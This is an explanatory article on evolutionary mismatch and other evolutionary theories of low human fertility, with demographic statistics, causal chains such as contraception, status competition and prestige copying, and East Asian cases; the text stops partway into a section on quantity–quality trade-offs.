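# Evolutionary mismatch as an explanation of low fertility

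## The puzzle of low fertility and what a mismatch is

A population has low fertility when its members have too few children to replace themselves. Most rich countries and many poorer ones now have low fertility. Evolutionary mismatch is one proposed explanation. People inherit motives, such as the desires for sex and status, that usually led to children in the environments where humans evolved. In this explanation, the same motives lead to fewer children among people who have contraceptives, live in cities among strangers, follow mass media and stay in education into their twenties. According to rival theories, small families still leave people with more descendants in later generations, or they spread because people copy one another.

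### How low fertility is

Demographers usually measure fertility by the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate for women of that age in a given year. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory 2026), which gives provisional US statistics for 2025, reports 52.2 births per 1,000 women aged 20 to 24, 85.6 at ages 25 to 29, 96.2 at 30 to 34 and 55.1 at 35 to 39, with much lower rates among teenagers and women over 40. The rates for all the five-year age bands add up to 314.8. Because a woman spends five years in each band, 1,000 women who passed through all of them at these rates would have 5 × 314.8 = 1,574 children, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal calculated the same figure, according to To Vima.

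The replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population replaces itself without migration. It is higher than two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* calculates it for Britain. Women there need about 2.06 births to have one daughter, and 98% of girls live to reproductive age, so the level is 2.06 / 0.98, or 2.1. For the world, the same calculation is 2.08 / 0.94, or about 2.21.

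World fertility is now very close to that line. *Mapping the massive global fertility decline over the last 20 years*, from the French demographic institute INED, puts the global rate at 5.1 in 1965 and 2.8 in 2000. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still listed as the latest edition in October 2026, gives 2.25. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The UN projects 2.23 for 2026, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is too high because it misses recent falls in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They estimate at most 2.19, against a world replacement level of about 2.20, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They concede that measurement error could account for so small a gap.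 The decline itself is much less doubtful, since they found negative long-term trends in 219 of 236 countries and territories.

South Korea has been the extreme case. Its fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, and recovered to 0.75 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*. The final official figure for 2025 is 0.80, with 0.63 in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The recovery sped up in 2026. Births in the first nine months were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, and the third-quarter rate reached 0.9, The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reported. That is still less than half the replacement rate. If the 2025 rate persisted, each generation would be a little under two fifths the size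 of the one before it.

Japan's fertility rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, and its 671,236 births were the fewest since records began in 1899, according to *Baby Decline*, a Nippon.com summary of the health ministry's statistics. Very low rates are no longer limited to rich countries. For 2025, Qazinform gives rates of 1.51 for Mexico and 1.35 for Iran, while Colombia was down to 1.01 and Thailand to 0.87. The recent fall has been mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, according to the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

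These numbers combine the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, so they drop when women put off having children, even if those women catch up later. Some postponement is happening in South Korea, where between 2020 and 2025 the birth rate fell among women aged 25 to 29 and rose among those aged 35 to 39. But postponement cannot fully explain low fertility. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, followed women by year of birth, which avoids this distortion, and found more childlessness at every age and fewer children over a lifetime.

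### Why the fall is a puzzle

Biologists expect animals to breed more when resources grow. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, point to birds and mammals as examples, and note that Europeans did the reverse. The demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, took place while living standards were rising. In most of Europe, births per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three between the later nineteenth century and about 1970. In the second demographic transition, which followed, women delayed their first birth from their early or mid twenties towards 30, and often had fewer than two children. This delay is also biologically odd, since better-fed girls mature earlier and could start having children sooner.

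The puzzle is about fitness, which means success in leaving descendants or copies of one's genes, relative to others in the population. Births are only a rough guide to it, because a child who dies young or never has children adds nothing to later generations. Liu and her colleagues had church records and genealogies for 1,947 mothers linked to three Finnish parishes, who had their first child between 1880 and 1979. Births per mother fell from 5.3 in the first decade to 2.1 in the last. Over the same period the share of children who reached the age of 15 rose from 73% to 99%, and the number of children per mother who went on to have children themselves hardly moved, from 2.0 to 1.8. So a large part of the fall in births was no fall in successful offspring at all. (The sample contains only women who became mothers, so it cannot register a rise in childlessness, and complete information on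 whether the children bred exists for only about a third of the mothers.)

This reduces the puzzle but doesn't remove it. In the 1970s, about 96% of the children in the sample became parents. If that rate had also held in larger families, a mother who had five children, as her great-grandmother might have, would have had an average of 4.8 who became parents. Better survival would then have allowed people to increase their fitness greatly by having more children, yet hardly anyone did. Whether the rate would have held in larger families is one of the main points on which evolutionary theories of low fertility disagree.

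### Proximate and evolutionary explanations

Most public discussion of low birth rates concerns proximate causes, the conditions and decisions that lead directly to fewer births. The Straits Times links South Korea's long decline to soaring house prices and more women in paid work. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, attributes the declines from the 1970s to the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy and to a "mismatch", in a non-evolutionary sense, between what men and women want. She argues that men gain more from traditional roles, and that some career women delay having children or have none because they doubt that men will give up those roles. Kearney and Levine argue that short-term changes in income or prices cannot explain the decline, and point to a broad shift in adult priorities away from parenthood.

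No single proximate cause seems enough to explain low fertility. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and found that none fits the worldwide pattern. Aris adds the case of Singapore, which is rich and has set aside close to S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but whose fertility rate still fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The two economists suggest that modern life in general makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap, though they label this idea speculative.

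An evolutionary explanation tries to explain why people respond to such conditions by having fewer children. High rents may explain why a couple in Seoul puts off a baby, but not why people who are far better fed and housed than almost all their ancestors treat a small flat as a reason to stop at one, or why South Koreans in a 2024 government survey gave an average ideal of only 1.89 children. An account of how evolution shaped the couple's motives could explain this, with high rents as the condition those motives respond to. A full account needs both kinds of explanation.

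Proximate and evolutionary explanations also account for different things in the data. Inherited motives do not change in three years, so the South Korean recovery since 2023 must have proximate causes. The statistics ministry attributes it to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children. Evolutionary theories are better suited to explaining the long-run level of fertility and why it is so low in such different countries. Proximate evidence can still count against them, though. If modern contraception is the decisive novelty, births should fall when it arrives, so a population whose births fell earlier is evidence against that claim.

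### What a mismatch is

Male jewel beetles sometimes try to mate with beer bottles. They find females by colour, gloss, texture and size, and they prefer bottles to actual females because bottles have these features in exaggerated form. The psychologists Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) give this example in their conceptual review, *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*. They define an adaptation as an inherited trait typical of a species that has persisted because it solved some problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives did. Many psychological adaptations work as if–then rules in which a cue triggers a feeling or action. An evolutionary mismatch exists when a trait that raised fitness in past environments lowers it in a new one because the conditions the trait depends on have changed. This is also called adaptive lag, because environments can change within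 a few generations while adaptations typically take thousands to evolve.

Yong and colleagues distinguish three forms of mismatch. In the first, a cue becomes stronger, as with the bottle, or weaker, as when frogs in urban wetlands hear a weaker chorus of mating calls than they would in a natural pond and breed less. In the second, a new cue replaces the old one, as when moths that orient by the moon circle street lamps instead. In the third, the cue and the response are both normal but the result is new and harmful, as when migrating thrushes fly normally and hit a glass wall. Sex with contraception would belong to the third form, because desire and behaviour are much as they were and only the outcome differs.

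The label is easy to apply, and Yong and colleagues themselves put "ultralow fertility" on a list of modern mismatches that runs from short sight to loneliness. To make the claim good, someone has to establish four things:

1. There is an evolved mechanism, which the claimant can specify. "Humans evolved to reproduce" is too vague. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes the mismatch view as holding that human minds evolved to strive for sex and status, with no explicit concern for family size.
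2. The mechanism went with fitness in the past. Male beetles that pursued large glossy brown objects found females. The human equivalent is that people who pursued sex or status used to leave more descendants.
3. A novel condition breaks the link. Yong and colleagues warn against confusing mismatch with ordinary strain: anxiety under threat and stress in competition are old, and may show adaptations working as they should. Parents who delayed a birth in a famine ten thousand years ago were not mismatched to anything.
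4. The behaviour now costs fitness.

The last requirement is hard to establish because fitness is relative. If every couple in a country halved its number of children, the population would shrink, but nobody's share of the next generation would change. A total fertility rate of 0.8 therefore does not by itself demonstrate a loss of relative fitness. Testing for such a loss requires comparing people who have few children with otherwise similar people in the same population who have more, for long enough to detect any advantage that the children of small families gain later.

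### Three claims behind the word "adaptive"

Writers can mean quite different things when they say that small families are or are not adaptive. A couple might, for example, have one child and spend heavily on her schooling.

The claim might be that the couple are maximizing their fitness now, in which case they should eventually have at least as many descendants as they would have had with three children. Or it might be that their behaviour comes from a mechanism that once maximized fitness, such as a desire to equip children to compete with their peers. Evidence for this second claim lies in the past, and a low count of grandchildren today does not refute it. A mismatch occurs when a mechanism with this history produces behaviour that no longer maximizes fitness. The couple might also have one child because the people they admire have one. Such a habit can spread whatever its effect on fitness,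 provided that people adopt it faster than its bearers fail to replace themselves. The relevant evidence for this explanation is about who learns from whom.

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature disappears once it is clear which of these claims a writer is defending. Some remains, because the first claim and the mismatch view cannot both be right about the same behaviour.

### Three families of theory

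The anthropologist Colleran sorts evolutionary approaches to fertility decline into three groups. The table gives her description of each group and her judgments on whether low fertility is adaptive under the group's hypotheses.

| Family | Why people have few children | Does low fertility maximize individual fitness today? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, or adaptive lag | Evolved strivings for sex and status no longer lead to births, above all because contraceptives separate sex from reproduction | No |
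| Human behavioural ecology | People are good at weighing the costs and benefits of children, and modern economies reward heavy investment in a few | Yes, if small families protect a lineage, its social position or its safety from risk; no, if parents are building up skills or wealth that no longer turn into descendants |
| Cultural evolution | People take their norms from prestigious individuals, from the majority or from networks in which relatives have lost influence | No, although groups with small families may outcompete other groups |

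Only three of the twelve hypotheses Colleran lists make low fertility adaptive without qualification, and she judges that in advanced economies low fertility cannot count as maximizing fitness. Much of the field thus accepts that something no longer promotes fitness, but disagrees about what. The hypotheses also overlap. Colleran notes that two leading ones from behavioural ecology, on investment in children's skills and on inherited wealth, rely partly on the logic of adaptive lag, in that the parental strategy raised fitness in the past but may not now. Cultural theorists hold that the habit of copying successful people evolved because it was useful. They resist the label of mismatch because copying has always carried a risk of picking up harmful habits along with good ones.

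She also separates the origin of low fertility from its spread and its maintenance, which may have different causes. Contraceptives might keep births low in a country where something else first reduced them. A theory that doesn't explain why the first families limited their births could still explain why fertility is low today.

Colleran gives the mismatch view one paragraph in her 2016 review. She writes that many evolutionary psychologists hold it but that "there is almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective", and she sets it aside. The paper by Yong and colleagues ten years later is again a conceptual review. The view still lacks a formal model, so nobody can derive from it how far births should fall when a given condition changes. Any test has to start from particular mechanisms, because the general idea of mismatch is equally consistent with a fertility rate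 of 0.8 and one of 1.9.

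## How evolved motives could lower births in modern settings

Most proposed explanations of how motives that once led people to have children could now lower births follow one of four causal chains. Each starts with an evolved trait and depends on a change in people's environment.

| Chain | Evolved motive or habit | Conditions in the past | Conditions now | Predicted effect on births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
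| Contraception | Desire for sex, and attachment to infants | Regular sex led to pregnancy | Sex rarely leads to pregnancy unless a couple wants it to | Births fall to the number people want for other reasons |
| Crowds of strangers | Watching one's rank and avoiding a low one | Small bands, mostly of relatives, with narrow gaps in rank | Cities, mass media and wide gaps in wealth, with few relatives nearby | Status takes time and effort from courtship and children, and fewer relatives encourage births |
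| Mass prestige | Copying people whom others respect | Success usually went with more surviving children | Many admired people gave up births to reach their position | Habits that lead to small families spread |
| Delayed adulthood | Building up skills and standing before having children | A moderate standing was enough | Education lasts into the twenties and the required standing keeps rising | First births come later, and more people have few children or none |

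### Contraception and the execution of adaptations

Suppose a couple has a 20% chance of conceiving each month, so that the average wait is five months. Even if their desire for sex is unchanged, using a method that prevents 99% of conceptions lowers the monthly chance to 0.2% and raises the average wait to 500 months, or nearly 42 years, which is longer than a woman's fertile life.

In the mismatch account, selection gave people a strong desire for sex and a strong attachment to infants. For most of human history these were enough to sustain reproduction, because sex usually led to babies and attachment motivated people to care for them. A separate desire for a particular number of children would have added little to reproductive success, so people may never have evolved one.

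This account depends on the more general claim that evolved behaviour promotes fitness today only to the extent that today's conditions resemble past ones in the respects on which an adaptation depends. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, and Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, defended this claim against researchers who studied human behaviour by checking whether it maximized reproduction. One of those researchers, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that varied social behaviour might all express a single rule, to rear as many offspring as possible, applied to different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides reject this because an organism gets its genes at conception, and those genes became common through their effects in earlier generations. Even if people in some society have the number of children that maximizes their fitness, researchers still need to explain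 this by a mechanism that evolved under past conditions.

Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a much-repeated phrase quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Natural selection is easy to describe as a process with a goal because it favours designs that leave more copies of themselves. Minds really do contain goal-seeking systems, which represent some state of the world and adjust behaviour until that state comes about. Tooby and Cosmides think the opposing view wrongly assumes that the goal of these systems must be the "goal" of selection.

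Symons's discussion of sexual attraction suggests why selection would not have produced a desire for descendants as such. He argues that selection cannot have equipped men to detect a woman's age itself, only to respond to visible features, perhaps including skin texture, that reliably went with age over a long period. Fitness is even harder to observe. Nobody in an ancestral band could see how many great-grandchildren would follow from a choice, but people could feel lust, tenderness and shame. They pursued proxies, such as sex or status, that went with fitness in the past but are not fitness itself.

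Symons also gives a case in which a novelty misdirects evolved motives. Tobacco and cannabis had recently reached the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasted half a day. Men who smoked owned less, and men who owned less were less likely to marry. A researcher who expects behaviour to maximize fitness has to look for some hidden benefit in smoking. Symons sees no reason to expect one, because nothing in the Efe's past had shaped their response to these drugs.

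Symons counts an environment as novel if at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside its long-term range, even if everything else stays the same. Contraception meets this standard because it changes the chance that regular sex leads to pregnancy. As a side effect, Symons notes, women in societies with contraception look youthful for longer than ancestral women did, so the cues that guide attraction have also changed.

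One objection is that executing adaptations and maximizing fitness describe the same thing at different levels. A chess program only executes instructions, but it is still reasonable to say that it tries to win. The reply is that executing adaptations may no longer maximize fitness when conditions change. A good chess program still finds moves that tend to win in a position nobody has seen before, but the human taste for sugar does not fade when sugar becomes cheap and harmful. Human behavioural ecologists think reproductive decisions are fairly flexible, like the chess program's moves, while mismatch theorists think they are more like the taste for sugar. The slogan about adaptation-executers is compatible with both views, since a flexible system for weighing the advantages and disadvantages of having children would also be an adaptation.

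The contraception chain has a large gap because contraceptives let people avoid births but don't give them a reason to. A couple with perfect contraception could still have six children if they wanted six. Colleran points out that in sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't. People can use it to space births, to concentrate resources on a few children, or to put something else before parenthood. On its own, then, this chain predicts only that births will fall to the number people want, and explaining why that number is so low requires one of the other chains.

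The chain is also harder to test than it looks. Symons explains why a correlation between people's sexual desire and their number of children would be poor evidence about whether strong desire is an adaptation. If fever evolved to fight infection, for example, the animals with the highest fevers may still have the fewest offspring, because they are the sickest. A fall in births before modern contraceptives arrived would be better evidence against the chain, and several historical declines relied heavily on withdrawal. A defender can answer that withdrawal also separates sex from birth, but would then have to explain why couples began to use such an old technique so much more. Good evidence of a strong evolved desire for many children would be a more direct problem for the chain, because people using contraceptives would then be frustrating that desire.

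### Status among strangers

Yong, Lim and Li (2023), in *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, suggest that people may want few children because of an evolved concern about status. High rank brings resources, allies and mates, and the children of high-ranking parents are more likely to survive. In the past, people who paid attention to their status and felt anxious when it fell would therefore have left more descendants.

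In their account, this system developed in bands of up to about 150 people, most of them related. They could not store much, had to share valuable food such as meat, and disapproved of anyone who showed off. Rank depended on age, skill and usefulness to others. Differences in rank were small enough that a person could close them by becoming more useful, and a moderate rank was enough for a normal life, including a family.

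People in modern cities can compare themselves with far more people, some of whom will always be richer, better educated or better looking. Television and social media add people they will never meet, usually shown at their most impressive. The gaps between people are also much wider, and growing wealthier doesn't close them, because people judge their position relative to others. Someone who earns $30,000 where the average is $10,000 has higher standing than someone who earns $50,000 where the average is $70,000. Yong, Lim and Li infer that people respond by working for better jobs, more money and more visible possessions, which leaves less time and energy for finding a partner and raising children.

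In their 2026 review, Yong and colleagues developed this into the social evolutionary mismatch and competition hypothesis. Novelties such as artificial light and sedentary work should make people tired or ill, but only social novelties should make them feel that they are in a contest. The review describes several ways this could happen. People may treat the most successful members of a whole population as if they were local rivals. Signs of success that used to be hard to fake are now easy to produce and select. People also compare themselves with others all day, where they used to do so only at times. Researchers could test each idea experimentally. To test the effect of continuous exposure, for instance, they could show everyone the same material, in either one long session or several short ones, and measure how competitive people feel afterwards.

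The hypothesis makes three predictions about fertility:

- Take two people with the same income and housing. If one compares herself with carefully presented parents and partners from across the country and the other with her neighbours, the first should want fewer children.
- Among people who see a great deal of such material, having enough money for a family should do less to bring about births, because their idea of an adequate partner or parent has risen as well.
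- People should go on investing in status past the point at which it improves their chances of finding a mate or raising children well.

The review also argues that dating apps in effect put very large numbers of people into a single ranking. On this account, women, who are on average more selective, concentrate their attention on a few men at the top, and those men have little reason to commit. Other men and the women who attract the least attention must compete harder or drop out. Even people who form couples may be less satisfied because they keep seeing alternatives.

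The hypothesis predicts that people who think they can win the competition and don't feel free to leave it will strive harder. Those who think it is hopeless and feel free to leave will drop out, and may come to value single life over marriage. Both responses reduce births, so the hypothesis is easy to fit to any outcome unless researchers measure how winnable the competition seems, and how free people feel to leave it, before they look at who has children.

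A more basic difficulty is that status still seems to help men reproduce. Yong, Lim and Li report that in Japan men with full-time jobs and high incomes are the most likely to marry, and that in South Korea men with more income, education and job security have more children. They conclude that striving for status can lower births across a society while remaining essential to each person who wants a mate. But because fitness is relative, striving does not lower men's fitness if those who strive have more children than those who don't, so one of the conditions for a mismatch is missing. The situation is closer to an arms race, in which each man responds sensibly to the others and all end up with fewer children than they could have had.

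Only the prediction that people pursue status past the point where it helps them reproduce describes a mismatch in the strict sense. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that people who keep pursuing status after they have enough to marry and support children end up with fewer descendants than similar people who stop. The figures for men do not settle this, since a secure job can increase a man's number of descendants even if chasing the next promotion reduces it. They also don't cover women, whose career years overlap more closely with the years in which they can have children.

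History is another problem for this causal chain. Yong, Lim and Li date steep inequality to the spread of agriculture, which began about 12,000 years ago, yet farming societies with wide differences in wealth kept having large families until recently. So inequality alone cannot be the decisive new condition. The number of strangers and the reach of the media are better candidates, but births had already fallen a long way in many countries before social media existed. Yong, Lim and Li acknowledged in their 2023 paper that nobody had confirmed that population density or a shortage of prestigious jobs lowers fertility by making people feel they are competing, or had directly examined whether crowding and social media intensify comparison. It would count against the chain if people with equal resources wanted the same number of children regardless of the range of people they compared themselves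 with.

### Relatives who no longer encourage births

Crowds of strangers may also matter because they make relatives a smaller part of social life. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2007), in *Influences on communication about reproduction*, observe that traditional norms encourage behaviour consistent with maximizing reproductive success, while modern norms do not. They suggest that this is because a smaller share of people's social contact is now with kin.

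The evolved mechanism here is a slight bias in what people tell one another. A woman's mother or aunt shares genes with her and so, unlike a colleague, gains some fitness if the woman has children. Relatives should therefore be a little more inclined than other people to approve of births and to warn against leaving them too late. The difference in any one conversation may be tiny, but in a village where most conversation is among kin, it could be enough, together with natural selection, to keep norms favourable to large families. When people move away for work or study, most of what they hear about marriage and children comes from people with no genetic interest in the outcome, and the norms can drift.

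Newson and colleagues looked for the bias by asking participants to play an older woman advising a younger one about reproduction. They concluded that altruism towards kin appears to influence how people judge the reproductive decisions of others. Role-play can show what people think a mother would say, but it does not show that such advice changes family size.

In *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry into motherhood?*, Mathews and Sear (2013) studied actual births among women in the British Household Panel Study between 1992 and 2003. They counted how many relatives each woman named among her three closest associates outside the household. Women who named more relatives were more likely to have a first birth at every age, after adjustment for household composition and social and economic background. This fits the theory, but the link could also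 arise because relatives make motherhood easier by helping with childcare, or because women who hope to have children soon stay closer to their families.

Colleran adds that relatives do not always favour births. Their interests can conflict, for instance when siblings depend on the same family resources, and studies of their effects on fertility have produced very mixed results. The theory also does not easily explain the speed of some declines. Women in Singapore had about six children each in 1960 and 2.1 in 1975, and it is hard to believe that a slight bias in conversation could gradually erode norms enough to cause that drop in fifteen years. The theory might still explain why norms did not recover afterwards. If births fell just as fast where people still lived and talked mainly with their kin, that would be strong evidence against it as an explanation of the decline itself.

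### Copying people who gave up births for position

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, proposed in the 1980s that small families could spread even though they reduce fitness. As Colleran describes their argument, people can influence the next generation by having children or by becoming "cultural parents", whose habits other people's children adopt. The two roles compete for time. Positions such as chief executive are much scarcer than opportunities to become a parent, and the people who win them have often delayed or given up having children.

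Births could fall partly because people evolved to imitate those whom others respect, including in matters unrelated to their success. This tendency is called prestige-biased copying. It was an easy way to learn useful things when success usually went with having more surviving children, but it lowers fitness if success requires having fewer. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, whereas a mother of six who stays at home mostly influences her own children. Even if the teacher never recommends small families, pupils who admire her may take up her love of study and her ambition, and have few children later as a result.

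A simplified case shows when the process works. Suppose that each person picks up habits about family size from one other person, who may or may not be a parent. A small-family habit reduces births by 30%. It also helps people into visible positions, so that someone who has it is 20% more likely than average to be a model for other people's children. While the habit is rare, those who have it pass it on at 0.7 times the average rate through their own children and at 1.2 times the average rate through everyone else's. If *h* is the share of learning that comes from people other than parents, the habit's share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of

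0.7 × (1 − *h*) + 1.2 × *h* = 0.7 + 0.5*h*.

This is greater than 1 when *h* is greater than 0.6, so the habit spreads if more than 60% of learning comes from non-parents. At 50%, its share falls by a twentieth each generation, and at 80% it grows by a tenth. The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured.

The small-family habit needs a higher *h* to take over completely than to start spreading, because people who have it no longer stand out once nearly everyone does. The remaining large families have 1.43 (1/0.7) times as many children as the rest and attract 0.83 (1/1.2) times as many imitators from outside the family. With these values, they gain ground unless *h* is above 0.72. When *h* is between 0.60 and 0.72, the small-family habit spreads at first and then settles into a mixture with the large-family habit. The outcome depends on who teaches the young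 as well as on how much births set back a career. This may help explain why Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who are culturally isolated, often keep high fertility within a low-fertility society.

Colleran reviews several formal models that develop this idea. In Ihara and Feldman's model, parents pass on a preference for education, and more educated people learn more from teachers and other non-parents, which makes small-family norms spread faster. Kendal and colleagues found that such norms can spread through a population even under strong natural selection for high fertility, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Borenstein and colleagues modelled several linked groups and found that a less educated group can adopt low fertility at a lower level of education than it would in isolation. Fertility decline has spread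 in a similar way from more educated groups to less educated neighbours.

These models show that the process is possible if their assumptions hold. Colleran's main criticism is that they typically assume high-status people already have fewer children, which leaves open why those people reduced their fertility first. Boyd and Richerson attribute this to competition for scarce positions. But people competed for positions long before fertility fell, and in most societies before the demographic transition, high-status people had greater reproductive success. Competition can therefore explain the change only if something made it harder to combine advancement with having children, and long education is an obvious candidate.

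This sort of copying is also hard to tell from a calculated decision, because both would produce the same birth records. A young couple who see that a prosperous neighbour has two well-educated children may imitate the neighbour in everything and have two children as a by-product. Or they may conclude that two is the number they can afford to educate, as behavioural ecologists would expect.

Prestige would be hard to reconcile with a fall in births among people who had no contact with admired people with small families, or with a society where the most admired people have more children than their admirers. The South Korean men in Yong, Lim and Li's paper present the second problem. The successful ones have more children than the unsuccessful, which contradicts the idea that Koreans are simply copying the family size of high-status men. Prestige might still lower births there through the example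 of successful women, or through habits such as long education that lower everyone's births.

### Late starts and life history strategy

The last causal chain concerns the age at which people start having children. Humans have to build up skills and standing before they can support a family, and they may have evolved to wait until they have enough of both. This takes longer in modern settings, and the simplest consequence is that people have fewer years left to have children. The following table gives the largest number of children a woman could have if she had her last birth by age 40 and every pregnancy produced one child.

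| Age at first birth | Births three years apart | Births four years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6 |
| 25 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 | 2 | 2 |
| 38 | 1 | 1 |

If births are three years apart, delaying the first from 20 to 30 removes three possible children. A woman who starts at 30 still has time for four, and most women in rich countries have far fewer. Running out of time therefore cannot explain low fertility, except among women who start in their late thirties. A late start can still contribute, because conception becomes less likely with age, relationships may end before a second child, and some people who mean to have children later never do. South Koreans' average ideal number of children is more than twice their fertility rate, so these effects could explain part of the gap. But that ideal is itself below replacement, and lack of time does not explain why people want so few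 children.

Delay can also affect fitness when family size stays the same, because it changes the number of generations in a given period. In 175 years, a lineage with a generation time of 25 years goes through seven generations, and one with a generation time of 35 years goes through five. If each generation is 1.2 times as large as the last, the faster lineage grows to 3.6 times its original size and the slower one to 2.5 times. If each is only 0.8 times as large, the faster lineage shrinks to 21% of its original size and the slower one to 33%. Delay in itself is therefore a disadvantage only when each generation is larger than the last.

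Yong, Lim and Li explain the delay with life history theory, which biologists use to study how organisms divide time and energy between growth, mating and raising young. Organisms with a "fast" life history strategy reproduce early and have many offspring, while those with a "slow" one reproduce later and devote more time and energy to each. They count education and careers as modern forms of growth, and suggest that two kinds of cue push people towards a slower strategy. Crowding is a sign of many competitors, so it helps to build up one's abilities before having children. A safe and predictable childhood is a sign that one will live long enough to benefit from waiting. Both cues are stronger in modern cities than in any ancestral environment.

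This application of the theory is controversial. In a footnote, Yong, Lim and Li cite the demographer Rebecca Sear for the criticism that psychologists have moved far from the theory's biological foundations and derive psychological outcomes from it too liberally. They reply that some studies support the psychological version and that it is still being validated. They cite Daniel Nettle and Willem Frankenhuis, who treat it as a model in its own right, as a sign that further research may lead researchers to clarify the approach rather than discard it.

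This criticism matters because the predictions can conflict. When resources are scarce and competition is intense, people should delay births to become better competitors. When life is harsh and uncertain, they should have children early, while they still can. A poor, crowded city meets both sets of conditions. Yong, Lim and Li propose that the response to hardship depends on childhood, with people who grew up in safety delaying births and people who grew up in hardship having them earlier. The experiments they cite in support are mostly on attitudes and preferences. But a theory in which both safety and scarcity can lower births needs to specify in advance which people will respond to which cue. It also has to explain why a response that was once useful continues after a person becomes secure.

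The claim that starting late leads to smaller families is separate from the life history explanation for why people start late, and either could be wrong while the other is right. Delay would not be the main reason for small families if nearly all women who had a first child at 20 stopped at two, or if women who started at 32 eventually had as many children as similar women who started at 25. The life history explanation would fail if people from safe, crowded places started no later than others with similar education and income.

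### Why East Asia has gone furthest

Yong, Lim and Li test their ideas on the rich societies of East Asia, where fertility fell later than in the West but to lower levels. Japan's fertility rate fell from 4.54 in 1947 to 2.04 in 1957. Women in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had about six children each in 1960. The rate reached 2.1 in South Korea in 1983 and in Taiwan in 1984. The region's rates kept falling, although observers had at first thought they were converging on Western levels.

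The authors attribute this to the way East Asians earn status. They argue that cultures that value harmony avoid open contests for dominance and rely on "endowed" status, which comes from formal marks such as degrees and job titles. Everyone can verify these marks, but they are slow to acquire and lose value as more people have them. When most people finish secondary school, a school certificate no longer distinguishes anyone and the ambitious need a degree. When degrees become common, they need something more. As the required standing rises, people marry later, and because few East Asians have children outside marriage, they also have their first child later. Parents who expect to pay for their children to compete in the same way have a further reason to stop at one or two.

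The desire for rank also reduces the number of jobs that people find acceptable. A 2019 study by Yong and others found that Singaporeans rated the jobs available in their society as less prestigious than residents of Sydney and Melbourne rated theirs. This difference was associated with less desire to marry and a wish for fewer children. In another study, Koreans, people in Hong Kong, Britons and Australians agreed about the prestige of judges and doctors, but Koreans and people in Hong Kong gave lower ratings to occupations of uncertain rank, such as physiotherapy. Yong, Lim and Li think that when people shun such jobs, acceptable jobs become scarcer and competition for them gets worse. Policy has not easily reduced this competition. After China banned companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit in 2021, some parents turned to illegal tutors.

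They make a similar argument about luxury goods, which are also clear evidence of rank. In one comparison, Singaporeans were more materialistic than Americans, and their materialism was associated with less favourable attitudes towards marriage and children. Singaporean women had the highest material standards and gave more weight to a partner's earning power, which may discourage men who doubt they can meet those standards.

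The explanation is plausible, but this evidence supports it only weakly. Singapore differs from Australia and the United States in many ways besides its attitude to credentials, and both studies measured attitudes rather than births. Confucian respect for learning and hierarchy also cannot explain low fertility by itself, because it is far older and was present when Korean women were having six children. The authors recognize this, and argue that the culture matters only in combination with modern competition. That is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on the same untested links between competition and births as the rest of their theory.

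East Asia's low fertility has also become less exceptional since the argument about endowed status was published. In 2025, Thailand and Colombia, which the argument did not cover, had fertility rates between South Korea's and Japan's. If Thais and Colombians are preoccupied with credentials and rank to a similar degree, the argument will apply more widely than first proposed. If they are not, then fertility can fall to East Asian levels without that preoccupation.

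## Theories on which small families are or once were adaptive

If long education or the pursuit of status lowers births as a side effect, parents gain no descendants in return for having fewer children. Human behavioural ecologists have asked whether small families could bring such a gain because each child does better. This idea was first developed for birds.

### From clutches to families

Low (2024), in *A Biologist’s Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*, points out that Darwin suggested two limits on an organism's fertility in 1871: producing many young uses the parents' energy and exposes them to risk, and the young may be smaller, weaker or less well nurtured. Biologists now speak of a quantity–quality trade-off, in which each offspring's prospects worsen as parents divide their resources among more of them.

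In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack turned this into a theory of how many eggs a bird should lay. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that biologists before him thought birds laid more eggs where mortality was high because the species needed them. Lack replied that selection works on individuals, so birds that rear fewer young than they could are soon replaced by birds that rear more. A pair should therefore lay as many eggs as they can, on average, find food for.

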